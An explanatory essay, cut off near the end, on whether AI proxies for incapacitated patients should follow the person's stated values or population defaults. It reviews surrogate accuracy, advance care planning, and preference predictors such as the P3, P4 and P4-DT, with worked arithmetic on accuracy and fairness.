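# Whose values should an AI proxy follow? Individual preferences and population defaults

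## Deciding for a person who cannot decide

An AI proxy is an AI system that recommends or makes a decision on behalf of a particular person. Medical ethicists have developed the idea furthest, for patients who can no longer decide about their own treatment. Today a relative usually decides for such a patient, guided, when things go well, by something the patient once said or wrote. An AI proxy would also need guidance, either from what the person said they value or from a population default. A population default is a choice applied to the person because people in general or people like them would make it, or because it is standard clinical practice. The two sources often agree, but when they don't, whoever builds or uses the proxy has to decide which one it follows.

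### Capacity

Doctors ordinarily need a patient's consent, and a patient may refuse a treatment that everyone else thinks sensible. This rule applies only if the patient has capacity, which means being able to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. *Admission to intensive care*, a paper on decisions with very old patients, lists four abilities a doctor should check: understanding the information, appreciating the consequences, reasoning about them, and expressing a choice.

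A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to name the daughter who should speak for her but unable to weigh up an operation. In critically ill people capacity comes and goes, so staff may have to assess it several times. A patient who is awake can lack capacity, and someone with mild or moderate cognitive impairment may still have it.

Estimates of how many hospital patients lack capacity depend on which patients are counted. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 23 studies in medical settings and estimated the proportion at 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 44%; for psychiatric settings the figure was 45%. An earlier review, *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), put it at 26% of medical inpatients, against 2.8% of healthy older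 people. It also reported that clinicians recognised incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had lost it. This may partly explain why figures from routine practice are lower, since they leave out patients whose capacity nobody doubts. Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, followed 892 patients with an average age of about 83. Only 16% had a formal assessment, and 61% of those assessments found that the patient lacked capacity.

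The proportion rises steeply towards the end of life. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2019), seven in ten Americans over sixty who need medical decisions in their final days cannot make them.

### Surrogates, directives and two standards

A surrogate is the human who decides for a person without capacity. Surrogates are mostly spouses, children or other close relatives, and in much of the world they can't simply choose what they themselves would like. They are usually bound by substituted judgment, which requires them to choose what the person would have chosen with capacity. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate this standard into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have decided, in these circumstances, if she were able to?) and a moral claim (that the surrogate ought to decide the same way). The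 moral claim can be true even if surrogates are bad at answering the question, but Wilkinson and his co-authors doubt that a standard which so often yields the wrong answer does much for anyone's autonomy.

The alternative standard is best interests, which tells the decider to choose what is best for the person and to treat the person's wishes as one consideration among several. It does not presume that a longer life is better. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe how ethicists commonly rank the grounds for a decision, though laws differ. A surrogate should first follow what the patient actually said about treatment. If she said nothing, the surrogate works out what she would presumably want from her values, her past choices and her remarks on related matters. Best interests apply only if nobody knows any of this, or if the patient never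 had capacity. Funer and Hempeler explain best interests in terms of what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances, so the last resort in the accepted order already resembles a population default, even when no software is involved.

An advance directive is a document in which a person who has the capacity to make medical decisions states which treatments they want or refuse later. Many directives also name a surrogate. In the United States, the *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* court cases helped secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment ahead of time (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 then required providers to tell patients that they could write a directive. Advance care planning is the wider process in which people think about what serious illness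 would mean for them, discuss it with family and clinicians, choose a surrogate, write down their wishes and review them from time to time.

This arrangement is good in principle. The patient says what she wants, the surrogate carries it out, and there is a fallback for patients who said nothing.

### How well surrogates predict

In the standard test of a surrogate, researchers describe a hypothetical illness and a treatment to a patient and ask whether she would want the treatment. They then ask her surrogate to predict her answer, and count how often the two answers match. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) covers 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed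 the patient's preferences beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not.

Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the surrogates' 68% accuracy reflects less knowledge than it seems to. The figure also measures something slightly different from what substituted judgment requires. Surrogates are scored against the patient's own answer, which is a healthy, or at least competent, person's guess about what she would want in a state she has never been in.

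Newer reviews have found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 71% across studies that included dementia or cognitive impairment, with about half of the results between 64% and 75%. Two of those studies, with 60 and 235 pairs, also included questions about stroke, and in both the surrogates matched the patient only 36% of the time.

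The evidence conflicts on whether talking about a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. Clayton and her co-authors list five articles in which it did. In one, with 300 pairs, surrogates who had heard about the patient's wishes in detail had nearly twice the odds of a correct prediction. But a much larger survey in the same review, of 2,750 pairs, found no gain in accuracy from informal conversations or from a formal appointment as surrogate. Perhaps only detailed conversations help, and most families never have them. Some errors may also come from failing to picture the condition. In a very small experiment, with 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

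Surrogates also tend to overestimate how well they know the other person's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, questioned 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes on medical treatment rather well or very well. Yet 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, an attempt to restart a stopped heart) in their current health. Confidence did not guarantee accuracy, though the most confident respondents got about half a question more right out of three.

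Part of the error comes from the surrogate's own values. In October 2026 Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* with nearly 6,000 American adults. Each respondent read two cases of an 85-year-old in hospital, unconscious with a sudden severe illness, one with dementia and one without, and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. The researchers varied at random, among other things, whether the patient had a directive and what it asked for. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, the university's account of the study, gives the share of cases in which respondents recommended treatment:

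| What the directive asked for | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Comfort-focused care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

A written request for treatment raised the share of answers recommending it by about 25 percentage points for patients with dementia and 27 for patients without it. Even so, 59% of answers went against the written request of the patient with dementia. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient, as Psychiatric News reported in *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

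The respondents were members of the public reading short cases, not deciding for a relative, and the cases left out the patient's chance of survival and the severity of the dementia. Some respondents may have filled those gaps with reasonable guesses, though this better justifies the effect of dementia than the effect of their own preferences. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, an earlier experiment by the same group (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues), found that where the patient's wishes were unclear, people leaned towards the treatment they would choose for themselves. This isn't wholly irrational, because someone who knows nothing about a patient's wishes can treat their own as a sample of one from the population. But that is a very small sample, and there is no need for it when the patient has left a directive.

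Meier and her co-authors note that surrogates may still predict patients' wishes more accurately than physicians do, so none of this makes doctors the better choice. Many surrogates take these decisions seriously and come away with stress, guilt and lasting doubt about whether they chose rightly.

### Why planning ahead has not fixed it

If surrogates guess badly, it would help to have more people say what they want while they can. But many people never take part in advance care planning or complete a directive, Funer and Hempeler write, and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand or don't fit it. In *Older patients and intensive care*, a survey of older patients who were well enough to be interviewed, 36% had never considered life-sustaining measures, and 73% would rather leave the decision to somebody else, naming doctors and family members equally often.

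The harder finding is that planning has not reliably changed care even among people who do it. Three palliative care physicians, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, went through the evidence up to that year. A 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews found no sign that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals, and a 2020 review of 62 recent articles found no link either. Then came five large randomised trials: 1,117 patients with cancer, 12,479 nursing home residents, 759 older adults in primary care, 515 outpatients with serious illness and 282 patients with heart failure. None turned up a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care or the match between care and goals. (The trial with 515 patients tested the effect of pre-set options in directives, so it is weaker evidence about planning as such.)

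Their explanation is that planning works only if eight things go right. The patient has to be able to say what she values and which treatments would serve it in a future she is imagining. A clinician has to draw this out of her, and somebody has to write it down. When the time comes, the document or the surrogate must be available, and her wishes must not have changed. The surrogate has to decide as she would. The clinicians have to read the record, bring it into the conversation and honour it. The health system has to pay for the care she wanted. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 90% of the time and independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed 0.9⁸ of the time, or about 43%. Some steps succeed much less often. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which the care orders in the record agreed with the patient's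 expressed preferences only 30% of the time.

Defenders of planning reply that it was meant to be necessary, not sufficient. Morrison and his co-authors answer that producing documents takes money and attention, and that during the COVID-19 pandemic some overwhelmed hospitals followed the paperwork when they should have been talking to patients or their surrogates. They would rather have people appoint someone they trust and put the effort into the conversation at the time of the decision. Funer and Hempeler conclude nearly the opposite from the same disappointing record. They think planning needs better tools that are easy to use and that people can revise over time.

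The trials show that offering planning programmes to large groups does little on average. They leave open whether a clear statement makes a difference when it reaches the person deciding, and the dementia experiment suggests that it makes quite a lot.

### What an AI proxy would have to settle

An AI proxy could plausibly help with several of the eight steps, such as drawing out a patient's values, recording them and retrieving the record at any hour. It could also predict the patient's choice when there is no record. The two most discussed designs for this are the Patient Preference Predictor (P3), which infers the choice from survey data on similar people, and the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), which infers it from data about that patient.

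Whether an AI system should make such decisions at all is a separate question. Even if only a human should decide, there is still the question of whether the system may show that person the patient's own words, figures on what similar patients choose, or both, and in what order. If the system decides, it needs a rule for using the same information. Objections to machines at the bedside don't count against population defaults, since a doctor who tells a family what most people choose in this situation is also using one.

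The Swiss survey shows why a population default is attractive. Meier and her co-authors asked people whether they would forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack had left them without capacity and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. Of the respondents, 94.6% said they would, and their partners predicted their answers correctly 81.3% of the time. A rule that answered "forgo" for everybody would have been right about 95% of the time, more often than the partners, but wrong about everyone in the remaining 5%.

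Suppose a 74-year-old woman has had a severe stroke and lacks capacity. Five years ago, she said she would want CPR in such a state. Most people like her refuse it.

If the patient's heart stopped, a proxy that follows her own statement would recommend CPR, while one that follows the population default would recommend against it.

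## Population defaults and the people they fit

More than one default applies to the woman with the stroke. Most people like her refuse CPR, so a default based on their choices would withhold it. But hospital staff ordinarily start CPR on anyone whose heart stops unless that person has refused it, so under their rule she would get it. Neither default depends on anything she said. Anyone who wants a proxy to fall back on "the default" has to say which one and where it comes from.

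### Three ways to set a default

The hospital's rule is a clinical norm, a standard practice that staff follow for every patient in the same situation. It settles which mistake to risk when nobody has time to ask, rather than estimating what patients want. Withholding CPR from a patient who wanted it leaves her dead, whereas a patient who receives it against her wishes may survive, and her family can then ask the doctors to stop further treatment. Such norms are meant for acute emergencies. Doctors may then have to act before anyone can work out what the patient would have wanted, as the Technical University of Munich explains in *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*.

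Another way to set a default is to ask many people what they would choose and apply the most common answer, the modal preference, to everyone. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over whether they would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. After weighting to match the population, 65.2% said yes, so the modal default for older Swiss people would be CPR, which is also the clinical norm. But that question described no illness. When the same survey described a probably permanent loss of capacity, about 95% said they would forgo all life-prolonging measures. The clinical norm therefore suits most people who collapse in ordinary health but very few who are unlikely to regain capacity.

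A modal default also reflects any mistakes that most people make. Fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive CPR given outside a hospital, yet only 9.3% of the respondents chose the correct range, even though it was as wide as 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for age, health, education and other characteristics. If all of that difference came from knowing the odds, correcting everyone else would lower the share who want CPR to about 49%, and the modal default would change to refusing it. That is a strong assumption, because people who already dislike the idea of CPR may be more likely to look up the odds. But in earlier studies that Meier and colleagues cite, most patients declined CPR after clinicians told them the chance of survival.

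The choice of group matters too. In 2020 UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, reported that nearly 85% of 876 dialysis patients definitely or probably wanted CPR, although their likely outcomes are worse than the general population's. An older Swiss patient on dialysis belongs to both of these groups and to many others. Surveys can provide a percentage for each group, but no basis for choosing which group to use for her.

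The default can also vary from person to person. In that case, a statistical model estimates how likely the patient is to want the treatment, based on the choices of people who resemble her in age, sex, religion or other traits that correlate with treatment preferences.

### From the most common choice to the P3

This approach began with Smucker and colleagues, who reported in 2000 that modal preferences predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as accurately as the surrogates those patients had chosen. Boenisch, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) still cite the paper in *Consent in intensive care*, a simulation study of how closely families' views match patients'.

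Seven years after Smucker's paper, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed what they called a population-based treatment indicator. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. A doctor enters his condition and his characteristics into a computer, which looks up what similar people say they would want. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would decline antibiotics in that state, the doctor has strong evidence that he would too. (The 90% is invented for the example, and a real database would struggle to find enough such men to support any figure.)

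The surveys available in 2007 supported only a much cruder version. They showed that most Americans regard being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. In one national poll, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many people want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of a condition they find acceptable. Shalowitz and his co-authors combined these findings into a rule that doesn't use the patient's age, sex or religion. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't if the chance is lower.

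For the woman with the stroke, this rule's prediction depends only on her prognosis. If her doctors gave her a 2% chance of recovering those abilities, the rule would predict that she wants CPR.

To test the rule, Shalowitz and his co-authors searched published studies of surrogates for scenarios that involved life-saving treatment, described the likely outcome and reported what patients wanted. Many scenarios gave no numbers, so they counted a phrase like "unlikely to recover" as a bad prognosis. The rule relies on one crude question about prognosis, yet it matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, while surrogates, the people closest to the patients, matched them 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios.

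David Wendler, who had worked on the 2007 indicator, developed the idea into the P3 with Annette Rid in papers published in 2010 and 2014.

To build the P3, researchers survey a large number of competent people about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, record their demographic details, and work out which details go along with which choices. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters her details and her situation, and the model returns a probability, for instance that 72% of people like her would refuse treatment. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, recount the main objection to the method, that relying on group statistics fails to respect the individual even when the statistics are accurate. More accuracy would not answer that objection, but it would still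 matter to anyone who thinks the P3 is acceptable in principle.

### The Swiss test

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. They tried to predict whether people would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which is also the source of the 65.2% figure.

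They trained a simple model on demographic data alone, a clinical model on data that a hospital would probably find in an electronic health record, and a personalised model on fuller information about individual preferences. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode in which a physician and an AI researcher discuss the paper, describes the data in more detail. The demographic data included age, sex, marital status and children. The clinical data added medical conditions, body mass index, smoking, vaccinations and cancer screening. The personalised model also used answers about how much it mattered to people not to be a burden, not to die alone and to have physical contact, along with how often they prayed and how lonely, outgoing or open they were.

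Starke's team tested the models by fivefold cross-validation. They split the participants into five parts, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. The best model averaged 70.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This procedure guards against a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it can't show how well the model would work in another country or with seriously ill patients.

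All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. According to Code & Cure, about 800 participants had a partner in the study. The partners were correct about 58% of the time, the demographic model more than 60% and the personalised model more than 70%, so the personal data beyond demographics added perhaps ten percentage points. The hosts give no separate figure for the clinical model, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from medical data. They also report that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors. The other data could still have improved accuracy, since many weak clues can add up.

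The gain looks smaller when compared with a rule that needs no model. If 65.2% of older Swiss adults want CPR, answering "CPR" for everyone is right about 65% of the time. The best model was five or six points more accurate, and the demographic model did no better than this rule if it scored in the low sixties. The 65% baseline is approximate because the 65.2% is a weighted figure for a somewhat different set of respondents.

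The partners' 58% also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and many of them gave it. In the study of couples from the same survey, Meier and colleagues found 27% of people wrong about their partner's wishes on CPR. If Starke's partners were wrong equally often and right 58% of the time, the other 15% didn't know, and those who gave an answer would have been right about 68% of the time (58 out of 85). This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples, but it would cut the best model's lead from twelve or thirteen points to two or three. Counting "I don't know" as a failure is reasonable, because doctors need an answer. But a model that has to answer every time gets some of its hard cases right by luck, an advantage partners lose when they say they don't know.

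Earp and colleagues call the Swiss system a preliminary prototype of something like a P4, because the personalised model uses facts about the individual's values. But the model learned from other people what those facts imply. Its prediction for a woman who dreads being a burden depends on what others who share that dread chose, so it is still a population default, but for a narrower group.

### Why 68% is a poor yardstick

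Starke and colleagues add that their models were at least as accurate as typical estimates for surrogates in the literature. The 70.6% is higher than the best-known estimate, the 68% from the 2006 review. This is weak evidence that the model would beat surrogates, because the two numbers come from different questions asked of different people.

The 2007 test shows how much surrogates' accuracy depends on the questions. Surrogates scored 68% across all the scenarios in the review and 78% on the subset that Shalowitz and colleagues could use. The researchers suspected that the subset was easier because it had more questions about current health and about familiar things such as coma and CPR. The selection of scenarios alone made a ten-point difference, several times the difference between 68% and 70.6%.

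Some questions are easy because nearly everyone gives the same answer. On the Swiss question with 95% agreement, a model that scored 90% would beat the surrogates' 68% by 22 points but still do worse than always predicting the most common answer. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of that constant prediction and of real surrogates, on the same question about the same people. The comparison with partners in the Swiss sample provides the surrogate baseline, which makes it the better evidence despite the problem with "I don't know" answers.

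### Who gets the wrong answer

Suppose that 70% of a group would refuse a treatment and 30% would want it. A default of always withholding it is right for 70% of the group overall. It is right for everyone in the majority and for no one in the minority. Other ways of deciding can reach a similar average and spread the errors quite differently:

| How the decision is made | Right overall | Right for those who refuse | Right for those who want it |
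|---|---|---|---|
| Always withhold | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| A surrogate who is equally accurate for everyone | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| A lottery that withholds 70% of the time | 58% | 70% | 30% |

In a group of 1,000, moving from such surrogates to the default produces 20 more correct decisions, but 204 people who wanted the treatment, and whose surrogates would have known it, no longer get it. Real surrogates are probably more accurate for some people than for others, since they lean towards their own preferences, and someone with unusual values may well have a spouse with ordinary ones. The lottery shows that spreading errors for its own sake leads to many more wrong decisions.

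A P3 can help the minority by dividing the group more finely, but only when the division changes the recommendation for a subgroup. Suppose the 1,000 people fall into two equal halves, and 85% of one half and 55% of the other refuse the treatment. The characteristic that separates the halves is informative, but withholding treatment is still the best guess for both, and accuracy stays at 70%. If the refusal rates were 95% and 45%, the recommendation would change for the second half, and accuracy would rise to 75%. This is one reason why researchers can learn a good deal about preferences from extra data that adds little to a model's score. It is also a reason to show doctors the probability as well as the recommendation, because they should be much less confident at 55% than at 85%.

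Overall accuracy also does not show how well a model serves the minority. Out of 1,000 older Swiss adults, about 652 want CPR and 348 do not. A model that is right about 706 of them makes 54 more correct predictions than always answering "CPR" would. It might identify 54 of the people who would refuse CPR and make no mistakes about those who want it. With the same accuracy, it might instead identify 154 who would refuse, but also recommend letting 100 people who want CPR die without it.

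Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that these two kinds of error should not count equally. Wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction to staff not to attempt CPR, can be irreversible, whereas clinicians or relatives can still review a wrong recommendation to treat. He proposes penalising the first error more heavily when training a model. The effect on a default is easy to work out. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse CPR, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected cost of withholding is *k*(1 − *p*), and the expected cost of giving CPR is *p*. Withholding is then better only if

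*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the default follows the majority's preference. If wrongly withholding CPR is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, so a group in which 70% refuse should still get CPR by default. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The clinical norm makes sense for someone who sets *k* very high and knows nothing about *p*.

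But *k* also depends on a person's values. Someone who fears surviving with severe brain damage more than dying would set it below one. A designer who picks a single *k* for everyone imposes another, less visible population default.

### Whether treating people alike makes a default fair

A defender of defaults can argue that they are fair because they apply the same rule to every patient, rich or poor, whether the patient has a persuasive daughter or no visitors at all. This is an advantage over a system in which the outcome depends on who turns up at the hospital.

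Applying the same default to everyone does not give them an equal chance of getting what they want. Ahmad distinguishes several meanings of fairness used in computer science. One of them, equal opportunity, requires that a recommendation be equally likely to match a patient's actual preference whichever group she belongs to. If people are grouped by what they want, the 70% default matches the preference of everyone in one group and no one in the other, which is the largest gap possible. Another meaning, individual fairness, requires similar treatment for similar people. This sounds like the defender's argument, but patients who look similar may be alike only in the features somebody chose to record. Ahmad points out that two patients with identical clinical records may reason quite differently about death, one from a wish for independence and the other from religious duty.

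The best defence of a population default is that people with unusual values can opt out by writing a directive. This is fair enough for a well-informed person with a regular doctor, but it requires effort only from the minority. The people whose values differ from the majority's may also be the least likely to have them on file. Ahmad notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and that a model trained on population data may under-represent minority values.

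The obvious remedy is to add demographic data to the model, but then two patients who differ only in ethnicity can receive different recommendations about whether to be resuscitated. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which Ahmad attributes to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in preference. If designers leave ethnicity out, the model predicts Black patients' preferences largely from those of white patients. Forcing equal rates of such orders across groups would override real differences in preference. Ahmad would let cultural values influence the model but exclude the effects of biased record-keeping. That is the right distinction, but a dataset of past orders doesn't show which of the two influenced an order, and mistrust doesn't fit neatly into either category. A patient who wants every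 treatment because she expects doctors to give up on her too early has a genuine preference, even if her reason reflects badly on the hospital.

The arithmetic shows that a default isn't fair simply because it is uniform, but not that defaults are unfair to use. When nobody knows anything about a patient's wishes, any decision may be wrong for her, and a default that matches most people will at least be wrong less often than a coin toss.

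### The practical case for defaults

The strongest practical argument for a default is that it is available for people who recorded nothing. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments, points out that most people have not written a directive. A default also requires no effort from the patient, who doesn't have to imagine her own death to fill in a form or keep the form up to date. Even Funer and Hempeler, who prefer deliberate statements to predictions of any accuracy, accept that predictors might help when there is no explicit guidance.

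A default is also harder to distort in a single case. The dementia experiment found that surrogates tend to recommend what they would want for themselves, and a relative with a strong opinion can reinterpret a remark that nobody else heard. A company whose software summarises a patient's values could slant one summary without anyone noticing. If a hospital publishes its default in advance and applies it to thousands of patients, others can see when it departs from that default.

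The protection is weaker against whoever sets the default. A change to the survey question, the reference group or the value of *k* affects every patient at once. The leanings of a language model or a pre-ticked box on a form would do the same. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but interviewees worried that hospitals or insurers might use one to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minority groups.

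 A published rule does at least give outsiders something to audit, which they can't do with a conversation in a hospital corridor.

How much this matters depends on how the default is used. Shalowitz and colleagues described three options: doctors could show the prediction to a surrogate who still makes the decision, doctors could follow it in place of a surrogate, or people could state in their directives which of these they prefer. The last option would let people choose the default deliberately, which might be a sensible way to avoid paperwork for someone who expects to want what most people want. A major theme in the interviews with surrogates was that they, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The five who would not use a predictor said they decided by the patient's best interests anyway.

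Hospitals have adopted none of these uses. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) found no predictor in clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to ethical concerns. Developers have treated predictors as stand-ins for advance directives, which give a few general preferences for every setting. But a team treating a severe brain injury has to make a series of decisions as the prognosis changes and the family takes in the news. A prediction that the patient would probably want CPR is little help to a team that has already restarted her heart and now has to decide how long to keep her on a ventilator.

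## Eliciting one person's values and predicting their choices

The woman with the stroke once said that she would want CPR, but nobody asked her how long she would want to stay on a ventilator. Even a careful record covers only a few treatment decisions, so a proxy that follows a person's own values has to infer the rest from what she said. Designers have proposed training a language model on her writings, telling a model how she rates various values, showing it her choices in sample dilemmas, or searching her messages for anything relevant to the decision.

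### Training a model on a person's writings

The P4 began as an answer to the complaint that the P3 bases its predictions about people on the groups they belong to. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a large language model on one patient's data, which could include emails, blog posts, health records, transcripts of consultations or a shopping history. Other versions would use the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, her choices in specially designed experiments, or what her relatives report after she has lost capacity. In one version, the model would first be trained on population surveys, making it both a P3 and a P4.

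Developers then fine-tune a language model on this material. The model has already learned to predict the next word from an enormous collection of other people's text. Fine-tuning continues that training on the patient's text, adjusting the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce sentences like hers. Developers can give some material more influence by training on it more times, for instance ten times on her medical records and once on her shopping history.

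A doctor then describes the situation and asks the model what the patient would want. The model is meant to predict which treatment she would prefer, how she would want the decision made (for example, how much say her family should have), and how certain and how strong those preferences are.

In 2024 nobody had built a P4 for medical decisions. Earp and his co-authors pointed to a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works, which gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to new questions, and to models that had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers. They admitted that going from films to life-or-death decisions is a large step. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that this step is justified at all. A model could learn very well which words someone tends to use, and so write like her, without learning what she would choose.

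Fine-tuning also loses the circumstances in which a person said things. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who has spent most of her life in a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. She has often repeated this to her family, and still does because she fears their judgment, but she recently told a close friend that she doubts it. If her messages contain the old view 500 times and the doubts five times, a model fine-tuned on them will probably reproduce the old view. Giving extra weight to private conversations doesn't help, since she expressed both views in private. Giving extra weight to recent messages doesn't help either if she repeated the old view to her family last week.

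### Ratings and dilemmas

A cheaper method leaves the model unchanged and describes the person in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The simplest description is a list of ratings. The patient rates, perhaps from 1 to 5, how much she cares about living longer, being comfortable, staying independent and not burdening others. Software adds the ratings and the medical facts to the prompt, and the model returns a recommendation.

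*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how clinical models respond to patients' stated preferences, gives an example of what such a system could return. Its prompt told the model to support a physician and to integrate any stated values into its reasoning. The model had to return a recommendation, alternatives, a score from 1 to 5 for how aggressive the treatment was, and a true-or-false entry for whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation. That last entry is only the model's own report, so a developer who wants to know whether the values made a difference has to rerun the same case with different values and see whether the recommendation changes.

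Ratings have a basic weakness, which is that they don't say how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Suppose a treatment's worth to the patient is

*V* = *a* × (years gained) − *b* × (independence lost).

She may rate both longevity and independence 5 out of 5, but we can't work out from those ratings the ratio of *a* to *b*, which the decision depends on. Suppose she refuses an operation that would add two years to her life but leave her unable to dress or eat without help. To her, that loss outweighs two more years. If she would accept the operation for five more years, the loss is equivalent for her to somewhere between two and five years of life. A discrete choice experiment is an organised series of such questions.

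A system built on dilemmas takes a person's choices, and preferably their reasons, as input. It infers the trade-offs that would explain those choices and uses them to predict what the person would choose in a new case. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes such a system under development at the National University of Singapore. It learns from scenarios how a person's priorities shift with the circumstances, shows which values lie behind each recommendation and points out inconsistencies. Participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7% of the time. This is encouraging, but it is easier to agree with a suggestion than to make the same choice independently, and people who see the suggestion first may adjust their answers to it.

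### Twelve patients and their surrogates

The evaluation of P4-DT, a system described in an August 2026 paper, comes closer to the test that the P4 needs. The system drew on patients' ratings, their choices in dilemmas and their free-text answers. The researchers compared its predictions with those of human surrogates in 12 patient-surrogate pairs. P4-DT was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates on their own and 61.7% for surrogates who had seen its output. Adding both dilemmas and free text to the ratings raised accuracy by 15 percentage points.

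These percentages are consistent with 60 predictions, five per patient, with 49 correct for P4-DT, 33 for the surrogates alone and 37 for the assisted surrogates. If the 60 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 89% for P4-DT and from about 42% to 67% for the surrogates alone. These intervals don't overlap, so P4-DT's lead over the surrogates alone is probably not luck, though the true uncertainty is larger because five answers from the same patient are not independent. The gain from dilemmas and free text would amount to nine predictions out of 60, which a few unusual patients could produce.

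The surrogates in this study were also less accurate than those in the large 2006 review, who were right 68% of the time. The questions may have been harder, or these 12 surrogates may have been poor judges. Either way, a 27-point lead over them doesn't imply the same lead over surrogates in general.

The small improvement among assisted surrogates matters more for anyone who plans to use such a system as an adviser. The surrogates would have scored 81.7% if they had copied P4-DT's answers. By the count above, P4-DT was right 49 times and the assisted surrogates 37 times, so at least 12 times a surrogate saw the correct answer and still gave a wrong one.

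Several explanations are plausible. Surrogates cannot tell which of the system's answers are good and, like many of the Swiss couples, may overestimate how well they know the patient's wishes. If they trust their own judgment, they have little reason to defer to a system with no track record. They may also have thought, like some of those interviewed in 2022, that the decision was theirs to make, in which case they could believe a prediction and still reject it.

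P4-DT had the patient's own answers to similar questions, while the surrogates had their memories and, in the assisted condition, the system's output. Part of P4-DT's lead may come from the questionnaire rather than the model. A useful follow-up would let surrogates read the patient's dilemmas and comments before predicting. If they reached 80%, the hospital might need only the questionnaire.

### Whether example choices help

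Other studies have measured how much a model learns from a person's earlier choices, and they seem to disagree. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Value in Health*, 2026) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limitations on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

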